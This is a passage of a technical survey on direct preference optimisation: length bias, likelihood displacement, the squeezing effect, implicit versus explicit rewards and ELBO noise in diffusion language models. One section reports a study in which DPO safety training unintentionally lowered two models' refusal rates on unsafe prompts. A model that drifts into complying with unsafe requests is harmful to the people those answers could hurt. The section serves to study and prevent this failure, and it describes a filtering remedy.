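The length penalty subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the KL-penalised objective, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin in the loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's initial weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.27. At the same average length, models with the penalty won almost 20 per cent more often on dialogue and almost 15 per cent more often on summaries than models that relied on a high $\beta$ to limit length. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers. However, the penalty also gives less weight to pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains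 more.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute length bias to the loss as well as the data. They argue that summing log-ratios over tokens overestimates the margin when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter. This holds only if token log-ratios are positive on average. If training has lowered the probability of both responses, extra tokens lower the implicit reward.

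Their experiment still shows that differences in length can seriously harm performance. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from one dataset, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 per cent on five benchmarks after DPO on the first set, but 40.6 per cent after DPO on the second. The model trained on the second set scored only 6 per cent on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Performance may have fallen because long rejected responses contribute more token gradients than short preferred ones, so the updates mostly push probabilities down.

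### Sampling and averaging tokens

Lu and colleagues propose *SamPO*, which uses equal numbers of tokens from both responses. If the shorter response has $T_m$ tokens, SamPO picks $T_m$ tokens at random from each response and adds up their log-ratios:

$$m = \beta \sum_{t \in A_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in A_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}, \qquad |A_w| = |A_l| = T_m.$$

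For the pair with 200 and 400 tokens, SamPO leaves out half of the longer response in each update, possibly including the sentence that contains the mistake. The random sampling also adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3 nats to the log-ratio difference, or 0.3 to the margin, if no token is sampled twice. On the set with shorter preferred responses, however, SamPO raised the average score from 40.6 to 49.7 per cent.

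*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy and rewards a response with $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token. The loss subtracts a fixed target from the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Dropping the reference policy saves memory and computation, but nothing in the loss measures how far the policy has moved. Common phrases also get a high reward because they are common, whereas DPO would compare their probability with that under the reference policy.

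Lu and colleagues compared these methods on several models. In the table, the Llama column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge and adjusts for length. The other columns give win rates against the model before preference training, on 256 prompts each. The number after each win rate is the average answer length in tokens:

| Method | Llama 3, 8 billion | Dialogue, 2.8 billion | Summaries, 2.8 billion |
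|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2%; 422 | 74.5%; 250 | 61.0%; 54 |
| DPO with length penalty | 27.4%; 377 | 69.0%; 246 | 58.1%; 47 |
| SimPO | 31.3%; 375 | 78.9%; 15 | 33.3%; 32 |
| SamPO | 32.0%; 375 | 82.8%; 113 | 65.7%; 70 |

SimPO did well on the Llama model but reduced dialogue answers to an average of 15 tokens. One answer was just "Sure!", where the preferred response offered to provide links. The judge still gave SimPO a high win rate on dialogue, which is a reason to distrust that judge on very short answers. SamPO had the highest win rate in each column, although its lead was small over SimPO on the Llama model and over DPO on summaries. Its summaries were longer than DPO's, so equal token counts in the loss do not guarantee short answers. The length penalty barely shortened the dialogue answers, unlike in Park and colleagues' experiments with the same base model, so its effect seems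 to depend heavily on the settings.

*Length-normalised DPO* keeps the reference policy and replaces the sum of token log-ratios with their average:

$$m = \beta \Big( \frac{S_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{S_l}{|y_l|} \Big).$$

The Allen Institute for AI used this loss for its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) later used it with $\beta = 5$ in *Limite 1B* to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the example with 200 and 400 tokens, the loss with this $\beta$ reduces the standard deviation of the margin from 0.73 to 0.13. The effect of quality on the margin also shrinks. If that effect is spread evenly over the tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio stays about the same, but a single decisive mistake counts for less in a longer response.

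Averaging also weakens the link to the KL penalty. For two responses of equal length $T$, the loss equals the ordinary DPO loss with a coefficient of $\beta/T$. A coefficient of 5 therefore acts like 0.1 at 50 tokens but like 0.00025 at 20,000, so almost nothing restrains drift from the reference model during long reasoning. Averaging also pushes down the probability of each token less when the rejected response is long, as in GRPO.

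Prignano and colleagues trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. With a context limit of about 65,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 5.7 points on three mathematics benchmarks and fell by 1.5 to 4.9 points on four. With twice that limit, the average answer grew longer on all seven benchmarks, for example from 24,219 to 32,800 tokens on AIME 2026. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 7.7 points with the longer limit and 3.4 with the shorter one, so the shorter limit may have cut off some correct solutions. Averaging did not prevent longer answers, and without a comparable run using ordinary DPO, it is unclear whether it limited the increase.

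### A separate margin for each segment

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, move the sum over tokens outside the logarithm of the sigmoid. They split both responses into the same number of segments and give each pair of segments its own margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big( \beta S_w^{(i)} - \beta S_l^{(i)} \big),$$

where $S^{(i)}$ is the log-ratio of segment $i$. A single segment gives ordinary DPO. With many segments, noise in one part of a response no longer changes the weight of the rest.

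The drawback is that the loss matches passages by position alone. The tenth segment of a correct solution may state a result while the tenth segment of the wrong one is still setting up the problem. The weights also stay high after the policy has learned the preference. If the preferred response is ahead by 40 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, its DPO weight is 0.018. Spread evenly over 200 segments, the same lead gives each segment a margin of 0.02 and a weight of 0.495, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart.

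Oi and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. With 256 segments, accuracy exceeded DPO's by 1.1 to 3.7 points on similar problems and 1.4 to 3.0 points on competition problems. The loss also separated the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses more than DPO did, as the higher weights would suggest. Some of the improvement might therefore come from stronger updates, which a higher learning rate could also provide.

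On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the version of the method with 128 segments won 45.8 per cent of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 44.7 for SimPO and 40.3 for DPO. It was one of the two best of the nine versions on that benchmark. The version with 256 segments won 44.6 per cent, almost the same as SimPO. The results show a convincing advantage over DPO but not over SimPO.

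### Margins adjusted for uncertainty

All these methods treat a close call and an obvious preference alike. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use data in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the better response. A rating of $k$ sets a threshold of $\tau k$ for the margin, so a strong preference calls for a wider gap. A second quantity, the scale $u(x)$, allows for prompts on which preferences are less certain. The two can combine in different ways:

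$$\text{advantage-only: } \; \frac{m}{u(x)} - \tau k, \qquad \text{whole-residual: } \; \frac{m - \tau k}{u(x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma$ of the resulting score. With a margin of 1.5, a threshold of 1 and a scale of 2, the advantage-only score is −0.25 and the whole-residual score is +0.25. In the advantage-only version, uncertainty raises the margin a pair must reach, from 1 to 2 in this example. In the whole-residual version, the required margin stays at 1, and a larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to deviations from it.

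To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on a different four of the groups. Each auxiliary policy then supplies margins for the group it was not trained on. Using these margins and the annotators' ratings, a small network learns to predict the scale from features of the prompt. The scale must lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of one across prompts. It tends to be large where the auxiliary policies' margins fall short of the thresholds. The final policy trains with the network frozen, and neither the network nor the auxiliary policies are needed afterwards.

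Response length can distort this scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, of two prompts with the same thresholds and the same average log-ratio differences per token, the one with more variable response lengths can receive a larger scale. Their strongest method therefore combines the whole-residual score with length-normalised log-ratios.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset with preference ratings. A reward model compared each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts, and a GPT-4.1 judge compared them with fixed answers on AlpacaEval, with an adjustment for length:

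| Method | Wins against DPO | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Thresholds only | 54.8% | — |
| Thresholds and learned scale | 55.8% | — |
| Thresholds and length normalisation | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Thresholds, learned scale and length normalisation | 65.3% | 21.6% |
| SimPO | 58.9% | 15.3% |

The full method's answers were also about 4 per cent shorter than DPO's, so length does not explain its lead. The learned scale added only one point without length normalisation but almost nine points with it. The theory gives a reason to expect the two to work better together, but not by this much. Each result comes from a single training seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. Retraining the last three DPO variants with several seeds would show whether the interaction is real.

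The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. The method needs five auxiliary training runs, which its competitors do not, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune those competitors. One competitor, which adjusts $\beta$ during training, won only 8.7 per cent of comparisons against DPO and produced answers more than twice as long, so its settings may have been unsuitable.

It is unclear whether the scale measures human uncertainty. In the whole-residual model, a single pair of responses could reflect either a large difference in reward with a large scale or a smaller difference with a small scale. Most prompts in the training data have only one distinct pair, so the network must rely on patterns across prompts. A large scale could mean that people disagree about a prompt, or only that the prompt was difficult for the auxiliary policies.

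## How implicit rewards move during training and how well they rank answers

During DPO training, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall while the margin between them grows. The policy becomes less likely to generate the preferred responses, even though the loss keeps improving. Theory predicts some of this decline. The decline is harmful when the lost probability moves to worse responses, which can't be detected from the loss or the margin.

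### Why the loss allows both rewards to fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +10 and −10 nats give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13, and so do log-ratios of −10 and −30. But the preferred response has become about 22,000 times as likely in the first case and 22,000 times less likely in the second.

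The loss permits a joint fall but does not explain it. Consider a prefix where the preferred response continues with one token, of probability $p_w$, and the rejected response with another, of probability $p_l$. If training could set every logit separately, a step of size $\eta$ would add $\eta$ to the preferred token's logit, subtract $\eta$ from the rejected token's and leave the rest alone. For a small step, the preferred token's log-probability would change by

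$$\eta\,(1 - p_w + p_l),$$

which is never negative. A fall must therefore come from weights that different tokens share, or from later positions, where the two responses no longer have the same prefix.

### Supervised training on the preferred answers

Before applying DPO, developers commonly train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that the implicit rewards of preferred responses should then fall during DPO. On the reference policy's own responses, the log-ratio averages $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. If supervised training has made the reference policy's responses match the preferred ones, the implicit rewards of preferred responses must also fall on average.

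In one experiment, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on summaries of Reddit posts. When supervised training came before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell during DPO. Without supervised training, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of preferred responses stayed above zero. In a robotics task with a related method, implicit rewards rose when there was no supervised stage.

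A slightly more general identity accounts for the contrast. If $p_w$ is the distribution of preferred responses, their average log-ratio is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Suppose the KL divergence of the preferred responses from the reference policy is 20 nats, and DPO trains a policy that reduces it to 15. The log-probability of the preferred responses then rises by 5 nats on average. If supervised training has already reduced the divergence from the reference policy to 2 nats, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls whenever their divergence from the DPO policy exceeds 2 nats.

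The argument applies to averages over a distribution, but a training set is only a sample from it, so a policy could memorise the sampled preferred responses and make them all more likely. The predicted fall also starts slowly, because for small changes in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If the preferred responses lose probability steadily from the first update, something else is probably contributing.

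We also cannot tell from the identity which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO with this reference policy shifts probability from all the responses in the data to responses outside it, which could cause overfitting.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

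Their simplest experiments used DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each response was one token. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, yes | — |
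| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, yes | — |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes | — |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The same word can appear as both losing and gaining probability because the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space. The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to its harm. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign, while one of the smallest, from 0.65 to 0.44, moved probability to the opposite answer. Similar falls occurred in models without supervised training, so the KL argument cannot fully explain them.

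This happens because tokens share the model's internal representation of the text. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$, where $W_v$ is the token's *unembedding* vector and $h$ is the *hidden embedding* of the text so far. A DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. This changes every token's logit in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$.

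An invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the opposite answer can gain. Here $W_w - W_l = (1, 1)$, the step size is 0.1 and only $h$ changes:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

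"No" has gone from 6 to 7.3 times as likely as "Never", so the loss has fallen. Both words have a large negative first coordinate, which represents disagreement. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction happens to favour "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

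$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The first term estimates how much the update against the rejected response also lowers the preferred response's probability. The second estimates how much the update toward the preferred response raises that probability. The exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive, and they set them all to one.

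Response length strongly affects the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 400 would score $80{,}000 - 40{,}000 = 40{,}000$. Swapping the lengths would give −80,000. In real data, the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

To test the score, they trained three models with one to eight billion parameters on sets of 512 pairs, each drawn from a different part of the score's range. On UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, while sets with the lowest scores made the preferred responses more likely. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

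### A model that learned to refuse less

*Unintentional Unalignment* reports that safety training with DPO made two models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both answers were refusals, and another model chose between them. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

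Two refusals, like "No" and "Never", have much in common, so training a model to prefer one over the other can lower the probability of refusing at all. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs in which both answers complied. The training included no competing goal such as helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness in the data cannot account for the drop.

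Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the problem. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the problem returned when more were kept. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so a developer with reliable labels might get much of the benefit by selecting such pairs directly.

### The squeezing effect

Likelihood displacement can start at a prefix that both responses share. After the responses diverge, DPO pushes down each token of the rejected response at a prefix where it pushes no preferred token up. This can cause the *squeezing effect*, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying. Pushing down an already unlikely token moves probability from all other tokens to the most likely one.

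The softmax function is enough to produce it. Lowering the log-probability of token $v$ by gradient descent changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = -\eta\,(1 - p_v), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \;\; \text{for every other token } j.$$

The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and C belongs to the rejected response. After one large step with $\eta = 1$, C loses less than 0.001 and A rises to 0.953, but B, a reasonable alternative, falls by about half to 0.047.

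DPO's weighting does not prevent this, because it depends on the log-ratio to the reference policy, not on the response's probability. A rejected response to which the reference policy assigns extremely low probability still has a log-ratio of zero at the start of training, and its pair begins with the same weight of 0.5 as any other. Such responses are common when another model generated the data.

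Later work supports the mechanism and finds it in other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduces the redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, so the effect does not depend on DPO or language models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to rejected answers that are already easy to reject, whose gradients stay large and noisy even though their loss is small.

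Reinforcement learning can also cause squeezing. *SPS* (2026) describes how squeezing in GRPO makes the policy's output progressively less diverse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to GRPO and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. Squeezing should be slower when the policy generates its own data, because it draws a token with probability 0.001 only about once in 1,000 attempts, while a fixed dataset repeats the same unlikely response every epoch.

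### Anchoring the preferred response

The most direct remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The gradient of the preferred response's log-probability now has the coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m) + \lambda$, while the coefficient for the rejected response remains $\beta\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the upward push on the preferred response is 1.2 times the downward push on the rejected one at a margin of 0, and 6.6 times at a margin of 4. The anchor's relative effect is therefore largest when the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

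Pal and colleagues use a more selective anchor in Smaug. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the anchor keeps the preferred response's log-likelihood high when the two responses differ by only a few edits, a case in which DPO can lose accuracy. Edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback, which suggests that similarity between responses does not explain displacement in ordinary chat data, where answers usually differ in many places.

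In the refusal experiments, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more. This may be because the supervised term reinforces every preferred answer, even when both answers in the pair are harmful. Filtering removes many of these pairs.

Other methods instead reduce the downward pressure on rejected responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the gradient only where the rejected response is already very unlikely, since the policy learns little from suppressing it further. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften the pressure, and reports that this markedly reduces squeezing. Neither approach requires the policy to imitate the preferred answers, as an anchor does.

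### Ranking by probability

Implicit rewards can still rank two answers correctly after both rewards have fallen. A correct ranking does not guarantee that the policy is more likely to write the better answer, because an answer's probability also depends on the reference policy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Openly available models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored below 60 per cent on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four such models scored 40 to 42 per cent, or 53 to 54 per cent when the probabilities were adjusted for response length.

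They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the last factor adds only 4.1 nats to the log-probability ratio, which is the change that minimises the DPO loss. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 10 nats, the optimal policy still favours it by 5.9. Over the range of $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues considered, the median ranking accuracy of an optimal policy was 93 to 99 per cent without the length adjustment, and the real models' accuracy was far lower.

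A low average loss can hide this failure. To reverse a 20-nat preference for the rejected response, the margin must exceed 2, so the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to below 0.13. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a ranking in practice.

Still, probability is a questionable measure of quality for responses of different lengths. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 1 nat, a good answer of 400 tokens scores about 200 nats below a poor one of 200 tokens, and no realistic amount of preference training would make up the difference. This would explain why the unadjusted scores are below 50 per cent, since preferred responses tend to be longer. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a test of model quality either. They found that it rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from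 the reference.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

A fairer test is to compare the implicit reward with an *explicit reward model*, a language model with an extra layer that turns its hidden embedding of the whole response into a score. Both can learn from the same pairs with the same loss.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on three preference datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their results over the three training sets gives these accuracies:

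| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

Implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the accuracy of implicit rewards fell about 3 points more on unfamiliar data. One exception was Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, which averaged 60.1 per cent with the implicit reward and 56.3 per cent with the explicit one on RewardBench, a collection of difficult tests.

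The gap affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new answers from Gemma-2B and then repeated DPO on those labels. Over two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ruling out the explanation that these models rank answers poorly because they have to learn to write good ones, which is often harder than recognising them. A policy can reach a margin of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ by making correct answers at most 22,000 times as likely. If their probability started at $10^{-20}$, the policy would still almost never write one. They tested this on Hamiltonian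 cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model recognised correct routes in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward model, yet the policy generated no correct routes.

Implicit rewards may rank new answers poorly because they depend too much on the exact tokens. Suppose training leaves the hidden embeddings fixed and each response is one token. Each update then changes the unembeddings of only the two tokens in the training pair. For two tokens absent from the training data, the difference in log-probability never changes, so training doesn't improve how the implicit reward ranks them. An explicit reward can generalise to new answers if their hidden embeddings are similar to those of the training answers.

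Implicit rewards can rank paraphrases even less accurately, because raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another. In a test with paraphrased statements of agreement and disagreement, explicit rewards ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The next comparison used six models with one to eight billion parameters:

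| Training data | Test data | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Other mathematics | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

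These results confirm that implicit rewards can generalise badly, but they also show that explicit rewards are not always better on unfamiliar data. After training on chat, the implicit reward was almost 10 points better than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, and the token-level theory does not explain why. Razin and colleagues also found a gap of more than 10 points within the chat dataset, whereas Lin and colleagues had found a gap of at most 3. Lin and colleagues tuned $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs on that dataset, so training settings may account for some of the difference.

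### When is a fall harmless?

Evidence beyond the refusal results also supports the view that falling rewards are normal. DPO improves general instruction following in many models even as their preferred responses become less likely, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO gradient that makes preferred answers more likely from the part that makes rejected answers less likely. It finds that the second part influences behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training, and suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised training.

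But an expected fall can still do harm. The models in the refusal experiment had generated both answers in every pair themselves, which is close to the case where the KL identity predicts a fall, and they still began to comply with unsafe requests.

A developer can use this identity to check whether training has made preferred responses in particular less likely. The average log-ratio of fresh responses sampled from the reference policy estimates the fall that comes from the policy's overall movement. If that average falls by 3 nats, and the average for held-out preferred responses of similar length falls by 4, overall movement accounts for most of the fall. A fall of 40 nats for the preferred responses would show that they in particular had become less likely. Preferred responses from the training set would be less informative, because the policy may have memorised them.

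To detect squeezing, a developer has to measure token probabilities at individual positions. In squeezing, the probability of the most likely token rises while those of the preferred, rejected and unrelated alternatives all fall. A policy could also become more confident because it has learned the right answer, so the developer would also have to check whether the favoured tokens lead to good responses.

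The trained policy's outputs are the decisive evidence. In the single-token experiments, adding up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" would have shown that Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 was harmless. Long responses have too many acceptable versions to add up, but the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, or that refuse an unsafe request, estimates their total probability before and after training.

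## Diffusion language models, where the log-probability is itself an estimate

A masked diffusion language model fills in its response in a varying order instead of writing from left to right, and computing the response's exact probability usually takes a lot of computation. Training therefore uses random estimates of a lower bound on the log-probability, and the noise in these estimates enters every importance weight, KL penalty and margin.

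### Generating text by unmasking

A masked diffusion model starts with a response made entirely of mask symbols. At each step a network, the *denoiser*, predicts a distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position, using the prompt and the tokens already visible. The sampler picks one or more of these positions, draws their tokens and repeats until no masks remain. LLaDA, an open model with eight billion parameters, usually fills in the positions where the denoiser is most confident first.

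A diffusion language model can generate the same response in many orders. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that three tokens can appear in 13 different ways if some may appear together, and that a response of $L$ tokens has more than $L!$ possible orders. If the software picks positions at random, the probability of the response is a sum over all these orders. Each order needs its own passes through the network, because the order changes which neighbours the denoiser can use to predict each token.

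Suppose a response has two tokens and the model reveals them one at a time in random order. The response has probability 0.20 if the left token is revealed first and 0.05 if the right token is revealed first. Its overall probability is the average, 0.125, so its log-probability is −2.08.

### The evidence lower bound

The *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. In the example it is $(\log 0.20 + \log 0.05)/2 = -2.30$, which is 0.22 nats too low. For a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, a common form is

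$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_l}\Big[ \frac{L}{l} \sum_{i \,\text{masked}} \log p_\pi(y^i \mid y_l, x) \Big] \leq \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Each estimate involves two random draws. The first is the noise level $l$, the number of tokens to mask, drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to $L$. The second is the mask pattern, which determines which $l$ tokens are hidden in the masked copy $y_l$. The expression in brackets is $L$ times the average log-probability of the hidden tokens.

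The estimate depends heavily on the noise level because a few missing tokens are much easier to predict than a whole response. Suppose the average log-probability of a hidden token falls steadily from −0.2 when few tokens are masked to −2.2 when all are. For a response of 200 tokens, a single estimate then lies anywhere between −40 and −440 nats, with a standard deviation of about 115, even if the mask pattern adds no noise. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the noise level was the main source of variance in practice.

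### How the noise enters a log-ratio

A log-ratio is now the difference between two noisy estimates, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{old}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta, \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{old}}).$$

With independent draws, the standard deviation in the example would be about 163 nats. If both models score the same masked copies, their estimates rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels. A correlation of 0.999 would reduce the standard deviation to about 5 nats. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers, while papers on diffusion language models call it *antithetic sampling*.

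Exponentiating the log-ratio adds a bias, even if the log-ratio is correct on average. If its true value is $\delta$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\delta + \varepsilon}] = e^{\delta}\, e^{v/2}.$$

The average ratio is about 1.65 times too large at $v = 1$, and about 270,000 times too large at $v = 25$. If $v$ were the same for every response, this factor would only rescale the update. But if one response has $v = 0.5$ and another has $v = 2$, the second gets about twice as much weight relative to the first as it should, only because its probability is harder to estimate. Averaging several log-ratios before exponentiating reduces $v$ and therefore this bias, while averaging the ratios after exponentiating reduces only the variance of the estimate.

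### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, trained LLaDA with DPO, using estimated bounds for the four log-probabilities in the margin. The logistic loss is curved, so noise in the margin also biases the loss. For example, a true margin of 0 with a noise variance of 1 gives an average loss of 0.81 instead of 0.69. If $\hat{m}$ is the estimated margin, they prove that

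$$|\text{bias of the loss}| \leq \mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{m})}\big], \qquad \text{added variance of the loss} \leq 4\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{m})],$$

where the variances come from the random masks and the outer averages run over preference pairs. Reducing the margin's variance therefore tightens both limits. The second limit is very loose. In one setting it allows a variance of 8.8, while the measured value was 0.003.

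Their method, *variance-reduced preference optimisation* (VRPO), uses eight masked copies of each response and scores the same copies with the policy and the reference policy. It also gives each copy its own noise level. With $n_t$ noise levels and $n_m$ masks at each level, the variance of an estimated bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}) = \frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t n_m}.$$

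For a fixed total of eight copies, the second term is always $V_{\text{mask}}/8$, and the first is smallest with eight different levels.

Zhu and colleagues compared several settings. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming and Arena-Hard tests open-ended requests:

| Levels × masks | Shared draws | Variance of margin | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
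|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
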